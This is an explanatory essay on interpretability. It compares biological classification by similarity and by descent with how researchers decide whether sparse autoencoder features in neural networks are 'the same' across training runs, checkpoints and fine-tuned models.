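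But *Pax6* also shows why a single shared gene is not enough. Mice and flies both need a version of it to build eyes, but when researchers activated the mouse gene in a fly's leg, the leg grew tissue of a fly's compound eye, which is quite unlike a mouse's eye. The two animals evidently inherited a gene with an old role in sensing light and evolved different organs that use it. DiFrisco and colleagues therefore look for a whole mechanism that works as a unit, and they expect cells, tissues and organs to have different kinds of mechanisms. This approach is reasonable, but biologists still have to judge how much of a mechanism two parts must share.

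### Types of brain cell

The same problems arise in classifying the brain cells of a single organism. Neuroscientists began classifying these cells by shape in the nineteenth century and later also used electrical behaviour. They now mostly begin with gene expression, meaning how active each gene is in a cell. Their procedure resembles that of Sokal and Sneath, with cells in place of specimens and thousands of genes in place of characters. A program scores how similar the cells are and sorts them into clusters.

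In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) sorted about 4 million cells into 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. In *Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain*, Siletti, Hodge and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 3 million cell nuclei and found 31 superclusters, 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. These figures depend partly on how the researchers chose to separate groups, so they are not simply counts of cell types. In the mouse study, for example, the program merged two clusters unless enough genes differed between them by a large enough amount, and a stricter limit would have left fewer clusters.

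To compare kinds of evidence, researchers need several measurements from the same cell. In a technique called Patch-seq, they record a neuron's electrical activity through a fine glass tube, fill the cell with dye to show its shape and draw out its contents to measure gene expression. In *Integrated Morphoelectric and Transcriptomic Classification of Cortical GABAergic Cells*, Gouwens, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) used Patch-seq on more than 4,200 inhibitory neurons (neurons that reduce the activity of others) from the visual cortex of mice, and reconstructed the shapes of 517. Researchers had divided such neurons into about 60 types by gene expression alone. When the team required gene expression, shape and electrical behaviour to agree, they found 28 types.

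Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern among more than 1,300 neurons in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*. The broad families defined by gene expression had almost no overlap in shape and electrical behaviour. Within a family, these traits changed gradually between neighbouring types, often with no clear boundary. Gene expression, shape and electrical behaviour therefore agree well about the large groups but poorly about the small ones. Some of the disagreement may be measurement noise, since a recording from a single cell captures only part of its gene activity. But the gradual variation within families suggests that some of the finest clusters are divisions of a continuum.

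Biologists could instead group neurons by the cells they came from, since every cell in a body descends from the fertilised egg through a series of divisions. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the best animal for comparing the two methods, because its cells divide in almost the same pattern in every worm and biologists know the whole tree of divisions. In *A lineage-resolved molecular atlas of C. elegans embryogenesis at single-cell resolution*, Packer, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured gene expression in 86,024 embryonic cells and matched most of them to positions in the tree.

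For part of the worm's early development, a cell's descent predicted its gene expression increasingly well. It predicted gene expression much less well as cells in the nervous system and throat took on their final forms. When several branches of the lineage tree produced the same anatomical type of cell, most of them converged on the same pattern of gene expression. A classification by similarity would therefore group together cells that a classification by descent would separate.

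In the human brain, too, neurons that closely resemble each other may be only distantly related by cell division. In mice, most excitatory neurons of the cortex arise within the developing cortex, and most inhibitory ones migrate there from a region below it. In *Individual human cortical progenitors can produce both excitatory and inhibitory neurons*, Delgado, Allen and colleagues (2022) marked individual cells from the developing human cortex, followed their descendants, and found that some single cells produced both kinds. The inhibitory neurons these cells produced closely resembled those thought to come from the lower region.

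Wagner's approach suggests grouping cells by the mechanism that gives them their identity, whichever branch they came from. Six neurons in *C. elegans* detect gentle touch, and they arise from several branches of the cell lineage tree. Martin Chalfie and colleagues found that all six need two regulatory proteins, UNC-86 and MEC-3, to develop into working touch sensors. This is a causal reason to count the six as one type. However, four neurons that respond to harsh touch also need both proteins, although they differ from the gentle-touch neurons in shape and in many of the genes they use. A biologist who defined the type by these two proteins alone would group all ten cells together. Including the other regulators that make the harsh-touch neurons different would divide the ten into three types.

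## What do similarity and descent mean for features?

Biologists can group a worm's touch neurons by similarity or by descent because they have records of both. Researchers have many measurements of similarity between an SAE's latents, but the latents' origins are harder to trace, and it is not obvious what descent would mean for something that exists only inside a network.

### Three measures of similarity

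A latent has an activation pattern and a direction, so two latents can be alike in one but not the other. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines three measures of similarity. Below, h₁ and h₂ are the activations of two latents on an input, and d₁ and d₂ are their directions, scaled to length 1.

- *Direction.* This is the cosine similarity of the two directions, d₁ · d₂.
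- *Activation.* This is mean(h₁h₂) / √(mean(h₁²) × mean(h₂²)), with the means taken over many inputs. It is 1 if the latents are always active together in a fixed proportion, and 0 if they are never active on the same input.
- *Effect.* Remove one latent's contribution from the network's activations and record how the output changes. Do the same for the other latent, and compare the two changes over many inputs with a formula like the one for activation. The result is 1 if the changes always match up to a fixed proportion and −1 if they are always opposite.

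Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the first two measures can disagree completely, even when the latents reconstruct the activations perfectly. In their first example, the activations are always a multiple *z* of one direction *g*. Two latents both have the direction *g*, but one is active when *z* is 2 or less and the other when *z* is more than 2, so their similarity is 1 by direction and 0 by activation. In their second example, the activations are always *z* times the sum of two perpendicular directions. Each latent has one of these directions, and both have the activation *z*, so their similarity is 0 by direction and 1 by activation.

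A sparsity penalty makes the second example unlikely in practice, because a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions would incur a smaller penalty. The proof shows that neither measure is a safe substitute for the other, but it does not establish how often they conflict in trained SAEs.

The third measure is related to the other two. Suppose the later layers act as a fixed linear map *M*, so that removing a latent changes the output by *M* times its contribution. Then

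similarity by effect = similarity by activation × cosine of *M*d₁ and *M*d₂

In a real network this is a first-order approximation, which works when the contributions are small and the map is nearly the same for every input. It also implies that two latents that are never active together have a similarity of 0 by effect, even if both push the output the same way when active.

The map can also change the angle between directions. Two latents with directions proportional to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and most researchers would call them duplicates. But if the later layers ignore the first coordinate, the latents have exactly opposite effects, because only the 0.1 and the −0.1 affect the output. Conversely, directions at right angles can have identical effects if the later layers use only the sum of the two coordinates.

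### A latent that splits in two

Feature splitting shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose a latent P in a small dictionary is active with strength 1 on 100 inputs. In a larger dictionary, latent A is active with strength 1 on 64 of those inputs and latent B on the other 36. Both have the same direction as P. If we define a latent's energy as its average squared activation, A has 64 per cent of P's energy and B has 36 per cent.

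By direction, A and B both have a similarity of 1 to P. By activation, A's similarity to P is 64 / √(100 × 64), or 0.8, and B's is 36 / √(100 × 36), or 0.6. Similarity by activation is always the square root of the feature's share of P's energy. With a fixed linear map, the similarities by effect are also 0.8 and 0.6.

A researcher who counts latents as the same when their similarity is above 0.7 would match both A and B to P if they compared directions. If they compared activations, they would match only A and might report B as a new feature. If P had split into three equal pieces, each would have a similarity of 0.58, below the threshold, and P would seem to have vanished from the larger dictionary even though every part of it was still there.

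Suvorikova and colleagues avoid the threshold by modelling how energy could move from one dictionary to the other. Moving energy between dissimilar latents carries a larger penalty, and a program finds a plan with a low total penalty that accounts for all the energy in both dictionaries. In the example, the plan sends 64 per cent of P's energy to A and 36 per cent to B, so the researcher can see the split.

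They applied this method to SAEs trained on a very small story-writing model. Two latents from different SAEs responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75 per cent of one latent's energy to the other, but this made up only 54.76 per cent of the energy the other received. A narrow latent that overlaps with part of a broader one would produce figures like these. The researchers caution that such figures do not show that two latents have the same meaning or effect on the output.

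Comparing SAEs also raises the pheneticists' problem of how to weight characters. Suvorikova and colleagues asked whether the SAEs differed more from one another on stories about families than on stories about animals. The difference was 15 standard errors from zero when they weighted latents by energy, but only 1.5 when they weighted all latents equally. It was small in any case, about 2.6 per cent, and did not show up clearly in an analysis of three larger models.

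### What each kind of SAE can find

Researchers can compare only the latents that an SAE has produced, and the SAE's design limits what these can be. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) works out the assumptions built into three common designs. Latents have flat boundaries in both a ReLU SAE and a JumpReLU SAE, which turns off any latent whose activation is below a learned threshold. In either design, a single latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number *k* of latents active on each input, suits concepts that lie in different directions from the origin and all need the same number of dimensions.

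Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data, with clusters of points standing for concepts. In two dimensions, some clusters were so close to the origin that no straight line could separate them from the rest. Each latent received a score, which was 1 if it was active on every point of a cluster and on no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but no more than 0.5 on one that it could not. In another test, with five clusters of between 6 and 126 dimensions, the TopK SAE reconstructed a cluster well only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

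The researchers then built an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to how far the activations are from a learned point. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, but it tended to split one cluster into smaller ones. Its design replaces one assumption with another, that distance separates concepts. On activations from an image-recognition network, SpaDE's best latents matched the picture categories more closely than those of the other designs. That is encouraging, but people chose the categories, and the network may divide pictures differently.

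Choosing an SAE is like choosing which characters a taxonomist can record. A clustering program can produce the same groups every time and still miss a distinction that the SAE cannot represent.

### Christian Hennig on true clusters

Christian Hennig (2015) argues in *What are the true clusters?* that there are no true groups until someone says what the groups are for, so better measurements and a better clustering program would not be enough to reveal them. Hennig is a statistician, not the Willi Hennig who founded cladistics.

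Statisticians have no agreed definition of a cluster because they use clusters for different purposes. Some clustering methods avoid large distances within a group, which is useful for replacing each group with one typical member. But a biologist who used them to find species might split a species that varies a lot or lives over a wide area. Christian Hennig separates constructive aims, such as shortening a list, from realist aims, such as discovering species. Even with a realist aim, researchers have to decide which real difference they are looking for. For example, responses to an attitude survey might not form separate clusters for men and women, although the distinction is real.

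He does not conclude that clustering is arbitrary. Following the philosopher Hasok Chang, he takes reality to be whatever is not subject to our will, and he thinks observation should guide classification. Once researchers state their aim, others can check whether the method serves it.

The three measures of similarity suit different aims. Someone who wants fewer latents to read through could group them by activation, because latents active on the same passages can share a label. Someone who wants to change the network's behaviour would do better to group them by effect. A realist can accept all this and still care most about finding out how the network divides its own work. Christian Hennig would call that a legitimate aim, but he doubts that it helps to call the resulting groups natural.

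### What could count as ancestry?

Biologists who classify by descent do not need to choose the best measure of overall similarity. Four relations between networks look something like descent:

- *Checkpoints* are copies of a network that its developers save at successive points in one training run.
- *Fine-tuned models* are copies of a trained base model that developers have trained further, for example to hold conversations.
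- *Distilled models* learn to reproduce the outputs of another model.
- *Merged models* combine the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them.

Checkpoints are the most closely connected. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) show in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* that if each training step changes the weights only slightly, the activations also change only slightly, by at most *ηLG*. Here *η* is the step size, *L* measures how sensitive the activations are to the weights, and *G* is the largest gradient. They acknowledge that real training may not meet these conditions exactly.

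Successive checkpoints of a model are more like photographs of one animal growing up than generations of animals. Fine-tuning is closer to biological descent because many developers can copy the same base model, and each copy then changes independently.

### Following features through training

To follow a feature through training, researchers must decide when a latent at one checkpoint is the same as a latent at another. Xu and colleagues studied Pythia-410M, a language model with published checkpoints. They trained an SAE on the first checkpoint, used it to initialize the SAE for the next, and repeated this through the end of training. They then counted each latent as the successor of the latent with the same number in the previous SAE.

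Latents for single tokens, such as the word "century", were often present when the network's weights were still random. Latents for broader concepts formed gradually, and some latents changed from one meaning to another. The directions of many latents kept drifting after their meanings had settled, so a researcher who identified features by direction alone could lose track of one whose meaning had not changed.

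The weakness of this method is that a latent keeps its number even if its meaning changes. If latent 500 changes meaning, the network may have given an old feature a new role, or the SAE may have reused the latent for an unrelated feature. Xu and colleagues checked that their SAEs behaved much like SAEs trained in the usual way, but this does not show which happened in a particular case.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced another method. A crosscoder is an SAE that works on several sets of activations at once. The sets can come from different layers, checkpoints or models. On each input, the crosscoder uses all the sets together to compute one activation fᵢ for each latent. It then reconstructs each set *c* separately, using a direction dᵢᶜ that belongs to that set:

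x̂ᶜ = bᶜ + f₁d₁ᶜ + f₂d₂ᶜ + …

The sparsity penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the total length of its directions. If a latent isn't useful at some checkpoint, training shrinks its direction there almost to zero. Researchers can therefore plot the direction's length over time to estimate roughly when the feature was present. This method treats a feature as the same if it is active on the same inputs, however much its direction changes.

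Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, from the random starting weights to step 143,000. They found two main patterns. Some latents were present at the start, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, and most of these lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. More complex latents tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100.

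Ge and colleagues tested whether the length of a direction measures a feature's presence by training simple classifiers to predict from each checkpoint's activations whether a latent was active. The classifiers made more errors where the direction was shorter, with an average correlation of −0.87, which is good evidence that the lengths are related to the feature's presence.

It is harder to tell whether features survived the turning point at step 1,000. For most latents, the directions before and after it were nearly at right angles, so almost nothing persisted if we judge by direction, although the crosscoder represents each as a single latent throughout. Many of these latents had barely begun to form before step 1,000, so their earlier directions may be little more than noise. Widely spaced checkpoints also can't show whether the network turned one direction into another or lost a feature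 and learned it again. After the turning point, the directions rotated more slowly, and the final ones still resembled those from just after step 1,000.

Crosscoders also represent gradual changes of meaning poorly, because a latent has the same activation pattern at every checkpoint. If a feature for the word "woman" slowly widened to cover all words for women, the crosscoder would tend to record one latent fading and another growing. Palaeontologists have a similar problem when the fossils of a single lineage change slowly, because they must choose where one species ends and the next begins.

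Studies differ on how suddenly features appear, but they measure different things, so their findings may not conflict. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report clear thresholds in training and in model size. Xu and colleagues found that most features formed gradually, while Ge and colleagues found that some formed gradually and others suddenly.

### Do features merge?

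In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) asked both when features appear and when they become useful. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three language models with about a billion weights each. They estimated how much removing each latent would harm the model's choice between correct and incorrect verb forms. For triplets, they divided a latent's effect at each checkpoint by its total over all three checkpoints to get its share of importance at that checkpoint.

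In Pythia-1B, a latent for the word ending "-ists" had shares of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14 after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. A latent for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at the same checkpoints. The model came to rely on different features between the second and third checkpoints, although its accuracy hardly changed.

The third model, BLOOM, was trained on many languages. Early in training, it had separate latents for different languages, such as one for main verbs in English. Later, it had more latents that worked in several languages. However, one for relative pronouns such as "who" and "que" already worked in five languages at the earliest of the three checkpoints. Arabic and Hindi still shared fewer important latents with the other languages, and many of those Hindi did share were for punctuation.

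Bayazit and colleagues describe the single-language features as merging. If they are right, features do not form a tree even within one training run, because a branch can have two origins. But the network might instead have learned a new feature for several languages while the old ones became less important. A crosscoder would give much the same results in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to follow the weights that produce the old features and see whether the new feature uses those weights.

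Some difficulties remain when working with weights. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies a crosscoder to the weights that turn a language model's final activations into a score for each word. Each latent again keeps the same number across all the checkpoints. The paper notes that the weights can be broken into sparse parts in more than one way, so a continuous record for latent 500 could still be one of several possible histories.

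### From a base model to a chatbot

Model diffing is the comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version. Researchers hope that it will be easier than explaining a whole model, because fine-tuning usually changes much less than the original training did. With a crosscoder, they can look for latents whose decoder vector has almost no length in the base model. These "chat-only" latents seem to represent features that fine-tuning added.

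Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that most of them represent nothing of the kind. They trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and of its chat version. The crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents. Most of these also helped to explain the base model's activations. Minder and colleagues traced the error to two effects of the usual sparsity penalty:

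- *Shrinkage.* Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the latent's activation is 1, and the penalty's weight λ is 0.2. The penalty shortens each direction by λ/2, or 0.1. The direction's length is then 0.9 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, so the concept looks new although the base model already had a weak version.
- *Decoupling.* Suppose a concept has strength 1 in both models. One shared latent has a direction of length 1 in each model, so it costs 1 + 1 = 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent with the same activation also cost 1 + 1 = 2. The penalty gives no reason to prefer the shared latent, and the crosscoder may report one concept lost and another gained.

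To detect such errors, the researchers calculated how much of each chat-only latent would best explain the base model's activations, then divided this by the corresponding amount for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active latents in each batch. It does not penalise the length of directions, and a shared latent counts once towards the limit, while a separated pair would count twice. Most of its chat-only latents passed the test. Some responded to harmful requests, to false statements by the user, or to questions about the model's own feelings. About 40 per cent were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Adding the more chat-specific half of the selected latents to the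 base model's activations halved the difference between the two models' predictions at the start of a reply. Adding the other half reduced it by 6 per cent.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues also found that latents belonging to only one model are hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, they report that these latents tend to be active on more inputs and to have several unrelated meanings. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe a different approach, which starts with an SAE trained on the base model and trains it further to follow the changes. This resembles the method of Xu and colleagues and leaves the same uncertainty about whether a latent has kept its identity.

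Even the improved crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs. Biologists make the same distinction when they call a fly's balancing knob a modified hind wing instead of a new organ. Their evidence can include intermediate forms and the genes that control development. For fine-tuned models, the closest evidence would be checkpoints saved during fine-tuning and the weights that produce the feature.

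### Where the comparison with descent fails

Biologists can trace wings through the ancestry of the animals that have them, even though wings themselves do not reproduce. Features do not reproduce either, but networks can be copied, so we can trace features through the ancestry of networks. Features in two fine-tuned models are homologous if both derive from the same feature in a shared base model.

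Similar features in two models are not always homologous, even when the models share an ancestor. Suppose two companies fine-tune the same base model, and both chatbots end up with a feature for harmful requests. The two features are homologous if the base model already had the feature, and convergent if each company's training created it separately. In an intermediate case, both might have developed from a feature for violence in the base model. They would then be homologous as features for violence but not as features for harmful requests, just as the wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs but not as wings.

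Merged models do not fit into a tree of descent. A model made by averaging the weights of two others has two parents, so it belongs among the descendants of each, and the two groups overlap without either containing the other. Oaks that hybridise and bacteria that exchange genes raise a similar problem in biology. Biologists can replace the tree with a diagram in which branches rejoin, but they lose the nested hierarchy that makes cladistic groups attractive. Averaging may also cancel a weight that is positive in one parent and negative in the other, so a merged model could lack features that both parents had.

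Distillation is a harder case because the teacher passes no weights to the student. The student builds its own features while learning to match the teacher's outputs, much as a young bird may learn a song from an unrelated neighbour. Often the student starts as a copy of another base model, so its original weights come from a model other than its teacher. Bayazit and colleagues mention that David Baek and Max Tegmark had already used crosscoders on distilled models. Even if a shared feature were found, it would be unclear whether to call it inherited. That depends on whether ancestry requires copying or only a causal influence on what the student learns, and we cannot settle this by appeal to biology.

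Two networks trained separately from different random weights have no common ancestor with any learned features, so if both have curve detectors, the likeness is convergence, not homology. The networks often share their training data and design. Shared data explains why the same feature would arise twice, but neither the data nor the design gives the two detectors a common ancestor. Similarly, octopuses and humans live in a world where light behaves the same way, and biologists still say that their eyes evolved separately.

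Two runs that begin with the same random weights are a small exception. Ge and colleagues found that most latents in the first two layers of Pythia-160M were already present at the start of training. Two runs with the same starting weights could inherit these latents, but features that formed later in both runs would still be convergent.

### What grouping by descent can explain

Descent can explain why features in two models have similar directions. In some layers the axes are arbitrary, and in others the order of the neurons is, so two networks trained separately could represent the same property in quite different directions. A fine-tuned copy starts with the base model's axes and neurons. If its features point the same way as the base model's, the simplest explanation is that it inherited them. Similar activation patterns are weaker evidence of descent, because networks can learn them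 separately from similar data.

A feature's direction can therefore help trace its descent, somewhat as neutral positions in DNA do for biologists. Direction is largely free to vary, so a common task is unlikely to explain why two features' directions agree. As with DNA, the evidence fades with time. After enough further training, a feature's direction may have drifted too far to recognise, even if every step was small.

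Descent can also explain features that make no sense for a model's current job. A chatbot fine-tuned only on polite conversations may still have features for computer code or insults, because its base model learned them from other text. Comparing the two models could show that both have these features, but not why. If a feature causes trouble, a developer who knows whether it came from the base model or from fine-tuning knows which training data to examine and which other models may have it.

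However, classifying features by descent would not put all curve detectors in one group. InceptionV1's curve detectors would share a family tree with those in copies of InceptionV1, while a separately trained network's curve detectors would belong to another tree. To group them all, researchers have to rely on what the detectors have in common, and then explain why separate networks came to share it.

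## Do the same features turn up again, and what does that show?

Separately trained networks don't inherit learned features from a common ancestor, so a feature that appears in several of them needs another explanation. It may reflect a pattern in the data that any good network would learn. But researchers also tend to search every network with the same tool, which may produce the same result in any network. How much a recurrence shows therefore depends on what differed between the cases, including the search tool.

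Researchers have changed three things: the seed of the SAE, the seed of the network, and the network's data or design.

| What researchers change | What a recurrence rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE's seed | An accident of one SAE's training | The SAE's design |
| The network's seed | An accident of one network's training | The shared data, the network's design, or the SAE's design |
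| The network's data or design | A quirk of one data set or one kind of network | Whatever all the data sets have in common, or the SAE's design |

### Rerunning the SAE

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their random seed. The researchers matched latents between the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

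Paulo and Belrose found that two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same Pythia layer shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30 per cent. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. The standard for a match was demanding. In a layer of 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15. Still, the result surprised many people who had hoped that SAEs would list a network's true features.

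Some of the unmatched latents looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict well where the latent was active. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. A researcher who trained only the first SAE would have added the citation latent to the catalogue as a clear, well-described item, but might never have seen it if they had trained only the second. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the network uses.

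In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2. This let them estimate how often each latent reappears, whereas comparing two SAEs shows only whether it has a match. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, but few latents were close to that average. About half reappeared in at least 95 per cent of them, and about a tenth in 5 per cent or fewer.

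These figures are higher than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the two studies are not directly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder's directions, without requiring the encoder's to match as well. They also used a different network and a smaller dictionary, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries overlap more. Longer training reduced the share of latents that almost never reappeared, but that share levelled off at about 8 per cent, even after 10 billion tokens.

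Stable latents, the ones that reappeared reliably, also mattered more to the reconstruction and to GPT-2. The researchers tested this by removing random sets of latents. Unstable latents are active on only 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Even then, removing the unstable latents hardly affected the reconstruction and made GPT-2's predictions only slightly worse, while removing the stable ones did much more harm. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words, while stable ones responded more often to phrases and grammatical roles.

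This is good evidence that recurrence is related to something in the network, but it does not show that every unstable latent is unimportant. A latent that is active on one text in a million could matter a great deal on that text and still barely affect an average.

### The same region with different axes

A latent can fail to reappear even though the new SAE has captured the same information. Suppose one SAE has three latents with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A second SAE covers the same three dimensions with

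- (0.67, 0.67, −0.33)
- (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67)
- (0.67, −0.33, 0.67)

These are also at right angles to one another, so they are the original axes rotated. The highest cosine similarity between any latent in the first set and any in the second is 0.67, so a researcher using the 0.7 threshold would report that all three latents had disappeared.

Gerasimov and colleagues think that something like this happens to many unstable latents. They found that the directions that best summarised one SAE's unstable latents also summarised those of the other SAEs, almost as well as those SAEs' own best directions did. The region these directions cover is large, with an effective size of about three-fifths of the layer's dimensions, so two such regions would overlap considerably by chance. How closely the two sets of directions matched in performance is more persuasive than the overlap alone.

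Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial case in which they knew the true features. It had 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding features into a small region is therefore enough to produce unstable latents, although the researchers do not claim that it produces all of them.

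If this is right, the recurring unit is sometimes a region rather than a latent. Taxonomists would face a similar situation if they all drew the same boundary around a genus but divided it into different species.

### Is there only one right answer?

Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data would determine a single answer. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) apply this idea to SAEs. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data must give approximately the same directions and activations, ignoring differences in the order or signs of the latents.

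They prove that agreement on the directions is not enough. A small example shows why. Suppose two SAEs both have latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and may use two of them on each input. They can rebuild the activations (2, 1) in either of these ways:

- 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)
- 1 × (1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71)

Both are exact and use two latents. Researchers who compared the directions would find a perfect match, but the second latent would be active on this input in one SAE and inactive in the other.

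The trouble arises because the third direction is a mixture of the other two. Nelson and colleagues show that the activations are nearly unique if the latents that the SAE uses on any two inputs, taken together, are nearly at right angles to one another. The latents must also occur in enough different combinations, since no data could separate two latents that were always active together. They used these results to design an SAE that was more stable than the standard kind and reconstructed the activations more accurately.

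Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest case that a right answer exists. They assume that a network builds each of its activations from at most *K* directions out of a fixed list of *M*, that the directions are distinct enough to tell apart, and that all combinations of *K* directions occur with many different strengths. They prove that no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer latents per input, and that any smaller dictionary that describes them exactly needs at least twice as many latents on some inputs.

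As an analogy, they describe someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every morning and invents one word for the pair. The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes a second word meaning "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would have worked better. The argument is weaker for features like "Lily", which never occur without a more general feature. For these, the researchers prove only that an SAE can recover when each feature is active, not its exact direction.

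The theory predicts that SAEs trained on different texts should learn the same features when those features are common in both. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. They trained SAEs on five collections of text, including one drawn from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Across pairs of collections, between 26 and 59 per cent of the latents matched. For comparison, they ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. At most 15 per cent of those directions matched, and usually almost none did, so the similarity of the texts does not by itself explain the matching latents.

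This evidence favours a stable core of common features, but even in the best case about two-fifths of the latents had no match. Under the theory, this could be because some features are rare in one of the collections or because the dictionaries are too small, but a conventionalist could say it is because there is no right answer. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem, which shows what would follow if such features existed, does not prove that they do.

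### More agreement, fewer latents

An SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its latents are stable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data often had nearly the same reconstruction quality. But in one set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of the latents closely matched those in the fully trained SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million.

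Even these figures may be too high. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same number in both SAEs (2782, for example). That is very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights, in which case some of the agreement comes from the shared starting point.

Researchers can also change how they train SAEs so that different runs learn more of the same latents. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights when training SAEs on Pythia-70M. Among the latents that stayed in use, the share that matched closely across three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the penalty also disabled about 90 per cent of the latents. In the setting for which they give counts, the number of usable latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number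 of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, and most of the improvement in the percentage came from removing latents that did not match.

This could still be useful, because adding a surviving latent's direction to the activations was about twice as likely to change the network's output in the expected way. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary would have given much the same result without the penalty.

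High agreement can also arise merely because many latents correspond to single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. In most of the settings it tested on the language model Gemma 3 4B, more than half of the latents that recurred with a new seed corresponded to single neurons. In a dictionary of a million latents, only about 22,000 recurred, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

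The recurring latents in that study reflect the network's structure, since the neurons are part of it. But researchers could have listed the neurons without training a transcoder. A neuron may also respond to several unrelated things, so a unit that recurs every time may not be a single feature.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often judge a latent by whether someone can describe what activates it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this standard on networks that had learned nothing, which they made by replacing the weights of several Pythia models with random numbers. They trained SAEs on these networks, had a language model write a description of each latent, and measured how well the description predicted where the latent was active.

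In many settings, the latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the original trained networks new random numbers for each word every time it appeared, and the scores fell close to chance. The random networks probably scored well because they still pass on information about which word they received, which an SAE can recover. The random networks' latents mostly responded to one token or a few, and they did not become more abstract in later layers as those of trained networks did. The researchers conclude that a good description does not show that a network has learned the feature described.

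When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, many latents still received convincing descriptions, but the proportion that reappeared reliably across seeds fell sharply. At least in this network, then, checking for recurrence can expose latents that only look meaningful. A researcher who wants to trust a catalogue should ask for both convincing descriptions and recurrence across seeds.

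### From one network to another

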